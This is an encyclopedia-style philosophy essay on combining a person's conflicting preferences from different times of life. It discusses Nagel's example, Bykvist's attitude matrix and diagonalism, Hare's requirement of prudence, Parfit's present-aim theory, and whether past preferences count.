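# Combining one person's conflicting preferences from different times of life

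## How preferences held at different times come into conflict

People want different things at different times of their lives, and often no course of action can satisfy all of those wants. Thomas Nagel gave a much-discussed example in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A person prefers an adventurous life to a quiet one when she is young, and has the opposite preference when she is old. Suppose she has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. At twenty she would call her youth the better part of her life, but at seventy she would say the same of her old age.

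This is a problem for anyone who thinks that how well a person's life goes depends at least partly on her own attitudes, because she has had two sets of them. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) rejects the reply that we can say only that her youth is better for her relative to her attitudes at twenty and worse relative to her attitudes at seventy. That reply leaves no way of saying whether her life got better or worse as it went on.

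Changes of this sort are common. Bykvist's examples include choosing a career, becoming a parent, falling ill, moving to a new country and converting to a religion. Sometimes the person causes the change herself and sometimes other people cause it, for example by adopting her, while growing old just happens. Yet Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change* that decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has worked with fixed preferences for most of its history.

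### The two dates of a preference

Every preference has two dates: the time at which the person holds it and the time it is about. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare used these dates to separate three kinds of preference in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, a book-length study of Hare, explains them through his own smoking:

- Now-for-now: at his desk, he wants to lean back and smoke a cigarette at once.
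- Then-for-then: in an hour or so he will want another cigarette, and will want it for that moment.
- Now-for-then: he wants now that, when the hour is up, he will have the willpower to refuse it.

A then-for-then preference is a now-for-now preference held in the past or future. In both cases, the person wants something for the moment at which she wants it, so the term "now-for-now" can cover both.

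The smoker's difficulty comes from his now-for-then preference. His present preference about smoking a second cigarette in the coming hour is the opposite of the one he will have when that hour arrives, so he cannot satisfy both. If he had only now-for-now preferences, he might still have to choose which hour's preference to satisfy, for instance when the packet holds a single cigarette, but he would not disagree with himself about what to do in a given hour. A now-for-then preference can also be about the past. Nagel's person at seventy has a view about how she spent her twenties, and although she can no longer change them, her view may still bear on how good her life has been.

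### The attitude matrix

Bykvist sets out such preferences in a table that he calls an attitude matrix. For example, if the preferences concern two periods of equal length, youth and old age, the table has a row and a column for each period. The number in each cell shows how the person feels, during the row's period, about her life in the column's period. It is positive if she favours it, negative if she disfavours it, and zero if she is neutral. Numbers further from zero represent stronger attitudes.

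Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in the matrix for Nagel's case with numbers made up for the purpose:

| | About her adventurous youth | About her quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

A "self" here is the person during a period in which her preferences stay the same. Moreno states that this usage is a convenience and implies nothing about personal identity.

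The diagonal from top left to bottom right (10 and 7) contains the now-for-now preferences. The other two cells contain now-for-then preferences: the young self's dislike of the quiet years ahead, and the old self's dislike of the adventures behind her.

Nagel's story requires only that the young self give youth a higher number than old age, and that the old self give old age a higher number than youth. Bykvist's version has 4 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, so neither self dislikes either period, but each likes her own more. Moreno's version is harsher because each self dislikes the other's period.

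Bykvist also keeps the table simple by making some large assumptions. He supposes that the person's attitudes are steady within each period, that she is equally rational and well informed in both, and that she wants things unconditionally and for their own sake. He also supposes that a 10 at twenty and a 7 at seventy belong to the same scale. Much of his argument needs only the weaker claim that one attitude is stronger than another, but any rule that adds the numbers needs the shared scale.

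The way the ratings are added can change which period comes out ahead. Moreno's rows come to 5 for youth and 4 for old age, her columns to 7 and 2, and the diagonal alone gives 10 and 7. Youth comes out ahead each time, though by different margins, but this depends on the numbers she picked. Suppose the old self detests her adventurous youth and rates it at −12 instead of −3. The columns then come to −2 for youth and 2 for old age, which puts old age ahead, while the rows (5 and −5) and the diagonal (unchanged at 10 and 7) still favour youth.

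### Conflict and mere difference of taste

Opposite signs in the same column may not reflect a disagreement between two selves. In Moreno's example, a person loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them when she is old. Entering a positive number for her present attitude to grapes in old age would be a mistake, because liking grapes now is not the same as wanting her older self to have them. She would enjoy some grapes if she had them now, but she is content for her older self to eat something else.

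Moreno calls attitudes of this sort counterfactual. She makes the point again with a ring that someone receives only in old age and that her young self rates at −5. The young self may hate the idea of wearing the ring herself, in which case she need not object to her older self wearing it. Or she may mind that her older self will own it. The two selves want opposite things only in the second case.

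A conflict therefore requires preferences about the same thing at the same time. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, discusses a similar gap in Hare's argument about conflicts between different people. Hare thought that someone who vividly imagines being in another person's position comes to share that person's preferences about the imagined situation, and then has to balance them against his own. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher would like to cycle to his office, but two students waiting there would prefer him to drive and arrive sooner. The teacher imagines being one of the students and comes to want the teacher to drive in that imagined situation. But cycling today doesn't frustrate this new preference, because it is about a situation in which he is the student. His preferences are about different situations, so there is so far nothing to balance.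 The young grape-lover is in the same position with respect to her old self.

Some preferences about other times do pass this test. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy and hates both honesty and health. If that future comes about, his present preference will really conflict with those of his later self. A weaker sort of wish is conditional. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) imagines ordering a huge dinner and wanting dessert after it, without realising that he will be too full to want any. If he wants the dessert only on condition that he still wants it when the time comes, his present and later selves do not conflict over skipping it.

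How many of our attitudes to other times of life are like the grapes is an empirical question. Moreno guesses that many are. She accepts that people often feel real regret about a hard past, but doubts that the regret is usually as strong as their aversion was at the time. Her guess matters a good deal for Nagel's case. If the twenty-year-old's −5 means only that she would hate to live quietly now, and the old woman's −3 only that she would hate to be trekking now, they don't disagree. Each would happily leave the other to her own period, and only the 10 and the 7 would count.

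### Changes across times and across possible lives

Nagel's person changes her preferences within a single life, but preferences can also differ between the lives a person might lead. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist describes someone considering marriage who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and prefer being married if she does not. Her preferences are choice-dependent, meaning that they vary with the option she picks, and the two never occur in the same life.

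The two sorts of change can also occur together. Suppose this person is single and today wants to marry. If she marries, her preference will change over time, and it will also differ from the one she would have had if she had stayed single. Because an attitude matrix describes only one life, a choice like hers needs a separate matrix for each option and a way to compare the numbers for the life she leads with those for the life she does not.

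### Why better information does not remove the problem

One response is to set aside preferences based on ignorance or muddled reasoning and consider what a person would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. The economist John Harsanyi defined rational preferences in roughly this way. This approach resolves some cases. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions a man who wants to spend his winter holiday in the south of Sweden only because he hopes to go cross-country skiing, although it seldom snows there. He should lose this preference once he learns how rarely it snows.

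Bykvist replies that fully informed and rational preferences can change too. What a person would care about if she knew all the facts still depends on her psychological make-up and on what kind of person she is, and these do not stay the same for fifty years. Even if Nagel's person always knew exactly what mountain crossings and quiet evenings are like, she might still be drawn to the crossings at twenty and the evenings at seventy.

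One could avoid this by defining ideal preferences as the ones she would have if she cared only about what is truly valuable, and exactly as much as its value warrants. These preferences would never change. But Bykvist objects that her attitudes would then play no role in the theory. The list of valuable things would determine what is good for her, and we would no longer be asking what is good for her from her own point of view.

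A sceptic can still doubt that any changes are of the deeper kind. Strohmaier and Messerli raise the possibility that only a person's information about the world ever changes, although they argue that what people fundamentally want sometimes changes too. On the sceptic's view, the old woman likes quiet only because she has learned something the girl did not know. That may be true of some people, who have found out how adventures tend to end, but it seems hard to believe of everyone who has slowed down with age.

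### Three questions that may have different answers

The question of which preferences should take priority combines at least three questions: how good the life is for the person, what she should choose, and what someone helping her should do.

Bricker describes a man who reaches every goal he set himself when young, but in old age looks back with disgust at what he now thinks were vain pursuits. Bricker evaluates the life by the man's own standards, so he must combine two standards that disagree. He thinks neither the young man's verdict nor the old man's is acceptable on its own. The life would have gone better if the man had satisfied both selves, perhaps by turning himself into an old man who could accept his earlier goals, and worse if he had satisfied neither.

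Bricker's account of which life is best does not yet tell the man what to choose. By a prudent act, Bricker means the one that would in fact turn out best over the whole life, whether or not the man can know which act that is. Bricker also declines to say whether it is rational to act prudently. So at thirty, the man could accept the account and still ask why he should give up something he cares about for the sake of the old man he will become, whose values he finds empty.

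Moreno imagines a friend who can choose when to be with a person and wants to comfort her when she is worst off. According to Moreno, this friend should look at the row totals, which measure how well the person's attitudes are satisfied during each period. The column totals measure how good each period is for her as an object of all her attitudes, whenever she holds them. In the version where the old self rates her youth at −12, the friend should come in her old age, because its row total is −5 and that of her youth is 5, even though the column totals make old age the better period for her (2 against −2).

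Moreno also claims that the column total for an extra period shows how much a life gains from having it, but her own numbers contradict this. She takes the value of a whole life to be the sum of all its cells. A life consisting only of the adventurous youth would therefore be worth 10, and adding the quiet old age would lower this to 9, even though the column for old age totals 2. That column leaves out the old self's dislike of her youth (−3), which including old age also adds to the sum. The column total equals the change in the life's value only when the added self's attitudes to the other periods sum to zero.

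The helper is also dealing with someone else's life. A friend might be convinced that a quieter youth would be better overall for Nagel's person and still think it is not his place to steer her into one.

### The candidate rules

An aggregation rule takes the preferences that a person has at different times and returns one ranking of her options. These are the main candidates:

- Count only what she wants at a time for that time, which leaves just the diagonal of the matrix; Bykvist defends a view of this kind, called diagonalism, about how good each time is for her.
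- Let her present preferences decide, so that only the current row matters, a position that the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends against Nagel.
- Give each preference a weight that depends on how strongly she holds it and for how long.
- Average the utilities of her past, present and future selves (a utility being a number for how strongly a self values an outcome), as Bricker does and as Richard Pettigrew's picture of a person as a collective of selves, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, suggests.
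- Treat the times of her life as voters, each with its own ranking of the options.
- Rely on conditional preferences, by setting aside any preference that she holds only on condition that she still has it when the time comes.

Setting conditional preferences aside resolves Bricker's dessert example but not every conflict. Bykvist's wish to stay honest is not conditional in this way, so anyone weighing it against the wishes of his dishonest later self will also need one of the other rules.

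## Counting only what a person wants at a time for that time

The simplest way to handle preferences about other times is to leave them out and judge each period of a person's life only by what she wants for it at the time. Hare and Bykvist have both proposed rules of this kind. Hare's rule is about what a person should choose, whereas Bykvist's is about how good each period is for her, so someone can accept one and reject the other.

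### Hare's requirement of prudence

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare's requirement of prudence is that each of us must have, now, a "dominant or overriding preference" for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as much as possible.

Under this requirement, the preferences a person will have at a later time always override her conflicting now-for-then preferences about that time. If she now wants to spend next summer working but will want to rest when it comes, she should plan to rest, even if her present wish is strong and her later one will be mild.

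The requirement can still favor refusing a cigarette, even though it gives a smoker's present hope of refusing no weight against the craving he will have in an hour. It covers all later times, and at sixty he will presumably want to breathe easily at sixty. Preferences like that one may outweigh the craving even if his present hope isn't counted. Leaving out now-for-then preferences therefore makes little difference in much of everyday prudence. It matters more when none of the person's later preferences will support the present wish.

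Hare allows a person to care now about other times, because the overriding preference is itself held now and is partly about the future. But he holds that she should want for each later time whatever she will want for it at that time.

Rønnow-Rasmussen reports that Hare called the requirement a "simplifying assumption", which let him put off the question of whether a preference held for longer should count for more. Hare later said more than once that he could do without the requirement.

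Ingmar Persson objected in 1983 that the later preference may be less well informed than the earlier one. Suppose a woman expects that in old age she will have forgotten that her nephew robbed her, and will want him to manage her savings. Planning around that preference hardly seems prudent. Hare could answer that the preference is irrational, because she would lose it if reminded of the facts, and so should not count.

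Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this answer is inadequate, because whether a preference survives exposure to facts and logic depends on the person exposed to them. The woman might by then be so attached to her nephew that a reminder of the theft would not change her preference. It would pass Hare's test, and she would have to plan for it even if she now believes it will rest on muddled thinking. Rabinowicz has a similar doubt about Hare's treatment of imagined situations. Knowing that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist does not make him want now to cause pain in that case.

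### Hajdin's criticism

In *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, Hajdin (1990) remarks that the requirement neutralises now-for-then preferences but can easily look ad hoc. Hajdin tries to reach the same result from Hare's method of imagining oneself in another person's position.

On Hajdin's account, the thinker has to imagine what it is like for the other person to have his preference satisfied or frustrated. A man may want other people not to engage in homosexual acts, even if he will never know whether they do. If he never knows, satisfaction and frustration feel the same to him. The thinker can tell them apart only by using her own knowledge of what others do, which the method forbids, so imagining his experience gives her no preference. Hare calls preferences like the man's external, meaning that they are about something other than the holder's own experiences.

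Hajdin regards genuine now-for-then preferences as ill-formed in the same way, presumably because a wish held on Monday about Friday feels the same on Monday whatever happens on Friday. Hajdin adds that this conclusion would be fairly plausible if such preferences were extremely rare and most apparent examples were misleading ways of expressing some other preference.

Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that even if felt frustration matters, unfelt frustration may matter too. On Hare's principle, the thinker takes on another person's preference by imagining that she has it herself, and she can do this even if he would never notice that it was frustrated.

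The claim about rarity is also doubtful. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives the example of someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then he will be too selfish to want to. Another example is a dying person's wish about her burial. She will have no preferences at the time of the funeral, so Hare's requirement gives her wish no weight. Neither wish looks like a confused way of expressing something else.

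### Diagonalism

Bykvist's diagonalism can be stated exactly. For any period T in a person's life:

- T is good for her if and only if, at T, she favours T. The more strongly she favours it, the better it is for her.
- T is bad for her if and only if, at T, she disfavours T. The more strongly she disfavours it, the worse it is for her.
- T is neutral for her if and only if, at T, she is neutral towards T.
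- T is better for her than another period if and only if its value for her, fixed in this way, is greater.

Here "favouring T" means having a positive overall attitude to everything that goes on in her life at T. How good T is for her doesn't depend on what she thinks at T about other periods, or on what she thinks at other periods about T. So in Moreno's version of Nagel's case, both periods are good for her, and youth is better (10 against 7).

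One of Bykvist's arguments is that this standard is stable. Her youth was the better period whether we ask when she is twenty or seventy. This is an advantage over the view that each self's verdict is true only relative to her own time, but not over adding up the rows or the columns of the matrix, because those totals do not depend on when we ask either.

He also appeals to the resonance constraint, which says that something can be good for a person only if it appeals to her. A period of life can therefore be good for her only if it appeals to her while she is living it. This requires an attitude she holds during the period about that same period, and the diagonal contains these attitudes. If she was miserable at twenty, becoming fond of those years in old age does not mean they were good for her at the time.

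The constraint seems right, though it does not imply diagonalism. It rules out calling a period good for someone who disliked it at the time, but it allows that a youth she enjoyed might be slightly better for her because she later remembers it with pride.

Diagonalism can also handle cases where one self cannot grasp another's life. Suppose that as a child she is too young to understand adult life, and that as an adult she can no longer remember her childhood. Two cells of her matrix are then blank, but we can still compare how much she liked childhood as a child with how much she likes adulthood as an adult. Someone who adds rows or columns could also compare the two periods by leaving the blanks out of the sum. The case is a bigger problem for rules that require each self to compare the two periods, since neither of these selves can.

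Diagonalism can rank one period of a person's life above another even if she prefers the other period at both times. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person at the first time rates her life then at −2 and her later life at −4. At the second time, she rates her earlier life at 4 and her present life at 2. She prefers the first period both times, but diagonalism counts only the −2 for the first period and the 2 for the second, so it ranks the second as better for her. Bykvist accepts this because the person disliked the first period while she was living it and likes the second.

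Someone who judges her past by an ideal might know that she hated her early years of strict religious training and still think them the finest part of her life. Bykvist grants that some attitudes do depend on misremembering, and that a person with such an attitude would stop favouring the early years if she knew how much she had hated them.

A simpler case also supports him. Suppose that during the first period of her life a person rates both periods at 20, and during the second she rates both at −20. Neither self prefers one period to the other, but she loved her life in the first period and hated it in the second. It seems clear that the first was better for her.

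### Attitude, object or satisfaction

Suppose a person favours something and it comes about. Bykvist distinguishes three views of what exactly is good for her:

- On the attitude version, her favouring is good for her, because the world satisfies it.
- On the object version, the thing itself is good for her, because she favours it.
- On the satisfaction version, the combination of the two is good for her.

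When a person favours a period while living in it, her favouring, what she favours and the combination of the two all fall within that period, so all three versions can count the period as good, as diagonalism does. The versions differ when she wants something at one time and gets it at another. The attitude version then places the benefit at the time of wanting, the object version places it at the time of getting, and the satisfaction version places it at neither time alone.

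These placements correspond to three ways of reading the matrix. Adding up a row collects everything she wants during a period (the attitude version), and adding up a column collects everything she ever wants about a period (the object version). The satisfaction version gives the diagonal. Moreno doubts that the three theories really commit anyone to these sums, but uses their names for the readings. On her numbers for Nagel's case (10 and −5 for the young self, −3 and 7 for the old self), the results are:

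| Reading | Youth | Old age | Sum over the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (attitude) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Columns (object) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Diagonal (satisfaction) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Adding by rows or by columns gives the same total for the life because both include all four cells. The diagonal total is 8 higher because it leaves out the −5 and the −3.

Bykvist prefers the satisfaction version partly because he thinks a person's wellbeing at a time should depend only on what is the case at that time. The attitude version breaks this condition because whether a wish about the future contributes to her wellbeing now depends on what happens later. The object version also breaks it, because how good her youth was depends on what she thinks of it at seventy. But he does not want to rely heavily on the condition, since some philosophers reject it. It seems to imply, for instance, that knowledge of the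 past cannot make someone's life better now.

He therefore adds two counterexamples, which assume that a liking and a disliking of equal strength cancel out. The first is aimed at the attitude version:

| | About the first period | About the second period |
|---|---|---|
| First self | −2 | 2 |
| Second self | −4 | 4 |

Both rows add up to zero, so on the attitude version she is equally well off in the two periods. Yet she disliked her life in the first period and likes it in the second, which looks like an obvious improvement.

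The second counterexample, aimed at the object version, has the same diagonal:

| | About the first period | About the second period |
|---|---|---|
| First self | −2 | −4 |
| Second self | 2 | 4 |

This time both columns add up to zero, and the object version shows no improvement either.

Some of Bykvist's less schematic cases point the same way. In one, a person has a miserable childhood, wishes for a fulfilling future and eventually gets it. Both as a child and as an adult, she rates her childhood at −1 and her adult life at 2. The ratings she gives as a child add up to 1, which would make her childhood good for her because of something that had not happened yet. Bykvist finds it implausible that the future could even partly make up for her childhood, since her life is not fulfilling during it.

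In another case, an artist is too depressed to enjoy her successes but looks back on them with pleasure when she is older. She rates her early years at −1 while she is living them and at 1 later on. These ratings add up to zero, which would mean that her later pleasure cancelled the badness of the depression. Bykvist thinks her later feelings don't change how bad those years were for her.

Philosophers still disagree about when people benefit from getting what they want. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a view close to diagonalism, on which a person benefits only when she both wants something and has it, but adds that she must be aware of having it. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) argues instead that if we have to date the benefit of a satisfied wish about the future, the time of the wish makes the most sense. It also suggests that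 we think in terms of what is done for a person's sake.

Another of Bykvist's cases illustrates how that might work. A writer finishes her great work and at once falls into a coma. While she is in the coma, somebody sends off the manuscript and it is published. The person who sends it seems to be acting for the sake of the writer as she was when she wanted it published. The object version would place the benefit during the coma, when she has no attitudes at all. But the post also expresses doubt that benefits need dates, and Bykvist uses the possibility that they don't in his own account of whole lives.

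### Moreno's reply

Moreno thinks that both counterexamples confuse how well off a person is during a period, which Moreno's row totals measure, with how good the period is for her, which the column totals measure. Each life improves in one of these two senses. In the first counterexample, the row totals are both zero, but the column totals are −6 and 6, so the second period is much better for her. In the second, the column totals are equal, but the row totals are −6 and 6, so she is much better off in the second period.

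This doesn't fully answer the first counterexample, because Bykvist's complaint was that the person in it is better off in the second period, and by the row totals she is still equally well off in both. To explain the remaining intuition, Moreno uses her distinction between actual and counterfactual attitudes. If a person's attitudes to other times are all like the young grape-lover's, they drop out of the matrix and only the diagonal is left. Moreno suspects that diagonalism seems so natural because we have such cases in mind.

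But suppose the young self actually minds that her older self will own a ring. How well her attitudes are satisfied then depends partly on the ring, and Moreno thinks it arbitrary to ignore this merely because the ring arrives later. Moreno imagines what the two selves in the first counterexample would say. The young self would say that her own time was poor, but that the knowledge and hope of a better future made life worth living. The old self would say that her own time was good, but that knowing about her past struggles made life only just worth living.

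These speeches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the young self has the hope, and any comfort it brings, while she is young. The −2 is her attitude to everything in her life at that time, so it should already include this comfort, and adding 2 for the future would count it twice. Bykvist makes the related point that pleasure at the past can add to a person's wellbeing now because she is feeling it now.

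The 2 is a separate benefit only if it comes from the later success itself, not from anything she feels about it beforehand. Suppose two ten-year-olds have equally miserable lives and equally strong hopes, but only one will grow up to be happy. If Moreno is right, that child is already better off at ten. Bykvist would say that they are equally badly off at ten and that one will have a better life later. His answer seems more natural, but it assumes that wellbeing at a time depends only on that time. He probably needs this assumption more than he admits, because someone who rejects it can accept that the person in the first counterexample is no better off in the second period.

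### The value of the whole life

Bykvist limits diagonalism to the value of particular periods and concedes that attitudes to other times count towards the value of the life as a whole. The unhappy child who finally gets the life she always wanted therefore gains something, as does the writer whose book comes out while she is in a coma.

He also points out that people care about the order in which things happen. He would rather an intimate relationship start badly and end well than the reverse, and he wants to work hard before he is thanked for it. Such a preference does not fit in any cell of the matrix, because it is about a sequence of periods.

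On his account, satisfying such attitudes gives a life a better overall shape. He leaves open whether this good belongs to no particular time or jointly to the times of the wish and its fulfilment. Either way, it can make the life better without making any single period better.

The concession narrows his disagreement with Moreno. In her version of Nagel's case, diagonalism gives the periods a total value of 17. If the −5 and the −3 count in full towards the whole life, the life is worth 9, which is Moreno's figure. They would then disagree only about how to divide that value among the periods. But Bykvist does not say how much the two negative numbers should count. He suggests it may depend on how long the person holds the attitudes, how she came to have them, how closely her later self is connected to her earlier one, and how valuable the things she cares about are. Without those weights,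 diagonalism can rank the periods within a life but not whole lives.

### Ideals

Ideals are the hardest test for a rule that ignores now-for-then preferences, since they are typically unconditional. Take a woman of forty who is honest and wants to be honest at sixty, even if by then she no longer cares about honesty. Suppose that she will in fact become dishonest and be quite content. Some invented numbers help to compare the readings:

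| | About her honest forties | About her dishonest sixties |
|---|---|---|
| At forty | 5 | −8 |
| At sixty | 0 | 3 |

On the diagonal, both periods are good for her (5 and 3). The columns come to 5 and −5, which makes her sixties bad for her although she enjoys them. The rows come to −3 and 3, so she would already be badly off at forty because of the person she will later become. Diagonalism looks the most sensible of the three here, since we can admit that a contented cheat may well be having a good time without approving of her.

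Suppose that at forty she could sign an agreement that would force her to deal honestly at sixty, when she will resent it. If nobody else's interests are at stake, Hare's requirement counts against signing, because the only preference about her sixties that counts is the one she will have then. Changing the −8 to −800 would make no difference. This is hard to accept. Her ideal was never a prediction about what she would enjoy at sixty, so learning that she will enjoy cheating gives her no reason to give it up, and she might even see it as a reason to sign.

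Bykvist can say, more sympathetically, that her sixties are good for her while she is living them, but that her life as a whole is worse because she fails to live up to her ideal. Her life is worth 8 if the −8 gets no weight and 0 if it gets full weight. Whether she should sign could easily depend on where in that range the right answer lies, and diagonalism does not settle that.

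## Letting present preferences decide, and whether past ones count

If a person's present preferences decide what she should do, the woman of forty should sign the agreement that will force her to deal honestly at sixty, because she cares now about how she will behave then. Her later resentment matters only if she minds it now. This rule uses only the current row of the attitude matrix, which includes the now-for-then preferences that Hare's requirement leaves out.

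Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this kind of view the present-aim theory. In its simplest form, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. A second version counts the desires she would have now if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit preferred a third, critical version, which adds that some desires are irrational and that reason may require others.

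Under this theory, someone who cares now about being comfortable at eighty has a reason to save, so the theory doesn't imply that people should live for the moment. But liking something now doesn't count as wanting to have it later, so Moreno's young grape-lover has no reason to arrange for grapes in her old age.

Under this theory, what the woman should do can change over time. At forty she should sign the agreement, and at sixty she should get out of it if she can. These conclusions are consistent because each is about what she has reason to do at that time. The theory doesn't determine which period of her life is better for her.

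### The case for the present

The simplest argument for letting present preferences decide is that only what a person cares about now can move her to act. She is also the one who has to decide, and if she followed a rule that required her to act on values she does not hold, she would be acting as somebody else's agent.

In *Rationality and Time*, the second part of the book, Parfit adds an argument against the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever is best for herself over her whole life. Under that theory, she must be neutral between the times of her own life, but not between herself and other people. When a moralist asks her to make sacrifices for others, the self-interest theorist can ask why she should give up what she cares about for what they care about. A present-aim theorist can likewise ask why she should give up what she cares about now for what she will care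 about later.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) uses the following case only to argue against judging each moment by what a person wants for that moment, but it also helps the present-aim theory. Chinara has been planning a novel for years. While she writes it, she will badly want to have written a novel, but she will get little from the writing itself. Once it is finished, she will stop caring, as she has heard writers do. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems quite rational for her to start. The present-aim theory can explain this if she already wants to have written the book.

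The argument from motivation does not show that only present preferences give a person reasons to act. When someone relieves a stranger's pain, her own concern moves her, but the stranger's pain gives her the reason. Similarly, a person may need some present concern for her older self before she will save money for that self, but the older self's wants may still be her reason for saving. Someone could even have a present preference for weighing all her selves equally.

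Pettigrew discusses a reply of this sort from the philosopher Sarah Moss. On this reply, a person's present utilities may already include how much consideration she wants to give to her values at other times, which would leave nothing to combine. Pettigrew agrees that this would be correct if utilities only summarized her preferences, but he thinks they measure something real in her mind. He distinguishes her local utilities, which record what she values at a given time, from the utilities she should use to decide. This leaves open how the second should depend on the first. The present-aim theory is a substantive answer to that question only if it is understood as the view that her current local utilities alone determine the utilities she should use to decide.

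### The current self as dictator

Pettigrew objects to that answer because it lets the current self overrule all the others. In his example, Aneri must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction, and the police job leaves very little. But police work would lead her to value conformity far more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

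If her present preferences decide, she should choose conservation. If only now-for-now preferences count, she should join the police, however much that changes her. Pettigrew thinks both rules are incomplete, because she needs to weigh what she values now against what she would come to value. The first rule would never let her give up her present values unless doing so served those values.

The word "dictator" is slightly unfair, since every self gets a turn at deciding, but the turns are unequal. A woman of twenty can ruin the health of the woman she will be at seventy, who can only ignore her younger self's wishes in return. Pettigrew imagines a group of captives whose kidnapper lets only one of them make decisions at a time and rotates the role. Whoever is in charge surely ought to consider what the others want. This is a good reply to the argument that present preferences should prevail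 because the present self is the one who decides, since having sole power to decide looks like a reason to consider the others.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, proposes a milder remedy than combining preferences from different times. The present self may follow her own principles provided that she protects things like health, education, income and basic freedoms, which her future self will need to follow different principles. A young athlete, for example, may devote herself to her sport but should also get an education that would support another career. This protects later selves without requiring anyone to predict what they will want. It would not help Aneri, who could keep her health and freedom in either job.

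### Four abandoned preferences

If preferences from other times count, past preferences pose a problem. When Parfit was young, he wanted more than anything to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems.

In an example from 1989, Hare describes a small boy who wants to be an engine-driver. He grows up to be a classical scholar and is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature when someone unexpectedly offers him a job driving trains. Should his boyhood ambition count at all?

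In Pettigrew's version, Blandine spent years hoping to play in a band, because she cared above all about exploring emotion through music. Recently she stopped caring about this and became committed to particle physics. Friends then invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics.

In a case that Pettigrew develops from Parfit and James Griffin, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has taken pride in facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest.

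The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit also held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. This might seem to imply that nothing after a person's death matters to her desires, since the dead no longer care about anything. Luper replies that this argument equivocates and that Parfit can avoid its conclusion, but he also doubts Parfit's case for the original claim.

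One argument for counting abandoned preferences appeals to future ones. Most people who reject the present-aim theory think that a young person should give some weight to what she will want when she is old, even if she doesn't want it yet. So they cannot dismiss Parfit's desire to be a poet merely because he no longer has it. They need a further reason to count future preferences but not past ones. A present-aim theorist can consistently dismiss both.

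### Counting them in full

Treating past and present preferences alike has unattractive results. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of her preferences matters, Tom should keep the house, frustrating what she wants now for the sake of a preference she has given up.

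Rønnow-Rasmussen also asks us to choose which of two worlds should continue. The first contains beings whose wishes for pleasant experiences are satisfied. The second contains no beings, but it has the things that its former inhabitants wanted to exist after them. If the dead inhabitants' wishes were strong enough, counting them in full would favour the second world.

These examples show that past preferences should not count simply in proportion to their strength. To show that they should count for nothing, we would need one of the following replies.

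### Three reasons for ignoring them

One reply is that the preference was conditional on still being held later, like the wish for dessert in Bricker's example. Parfit thought many desires are implicitly conditional in this way, though he said his wish to be a poet was not. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that such desires are so common, because a wish with this condition built in is rather complicated. People who change their minds may instead keep the old desire in a weaker form. Hare's boy probably never considered what should happen if he came to prefer Greek, so it is hard to say whether his wish had this condition.

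Another reply is that the earlier preference rested on ignorance. This is convincing for a small boy who knows little about driving trains and nothing about Greek literature, but much less so for Blandine, who practised for years and presumably knew what a musician's life is like.

Brandt uses a similar idea about Bill, but he faults the new preference. In Brandt's view, Bill's wish for a priest is not "ideal", so we may ignore it. Pettigrew objects that Brandt also ignores past preferences, which would leave Bill with nothing to decide by. Brandt could perhaps answer that we should go by what Bill would want now if he were calm, which may well be what he always wanted.

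Pettigrew instead suspects that Bill's values have not changed and that he is tempted to act against them out of terror, much as an anxious traveller may avoid flying without believing that the plane will crash. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is deeply moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Few people would object, although she has been an atheist for almost as long as Bill. The contrast suggests that our unease about Bill comes from doubting that he has changed his mind. If decades of earlier conviction mattered in themselves, we would be nearly as uneasy about Brenda.

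The last reply is that a past self cannot benefit from anything that happens now. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that, on the usual view, a desire is fulfilled when the desired event occurs, which can be after the person has stopped wanting it. The earlier self will not feel any pleasure, but someone who counts only felt satisfaction must also ignore many present preferences, such as Rønnow-Rasmussen's desire for his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows that they are.

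Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, mentions the possibility that satisfying a past preference produces a benefit in the past. This sounds odd, but it follows from the attitude version. If Parfit became a poet now, it would become true that his younger self was hoping for something that came about.

In 2003, Bykvist tried to avoid excluding preferences just because they are past. On his "harmony view", as Viganò reports it, an earlier wish about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. Parfit's wish to write poetry would therefore not count, but a childhood ambition that someone still has could. Viganò agrees that a later self may abandon earlier plans, and adds that it would be inauthentic for that self to stick to plans she neither shares nor supports.

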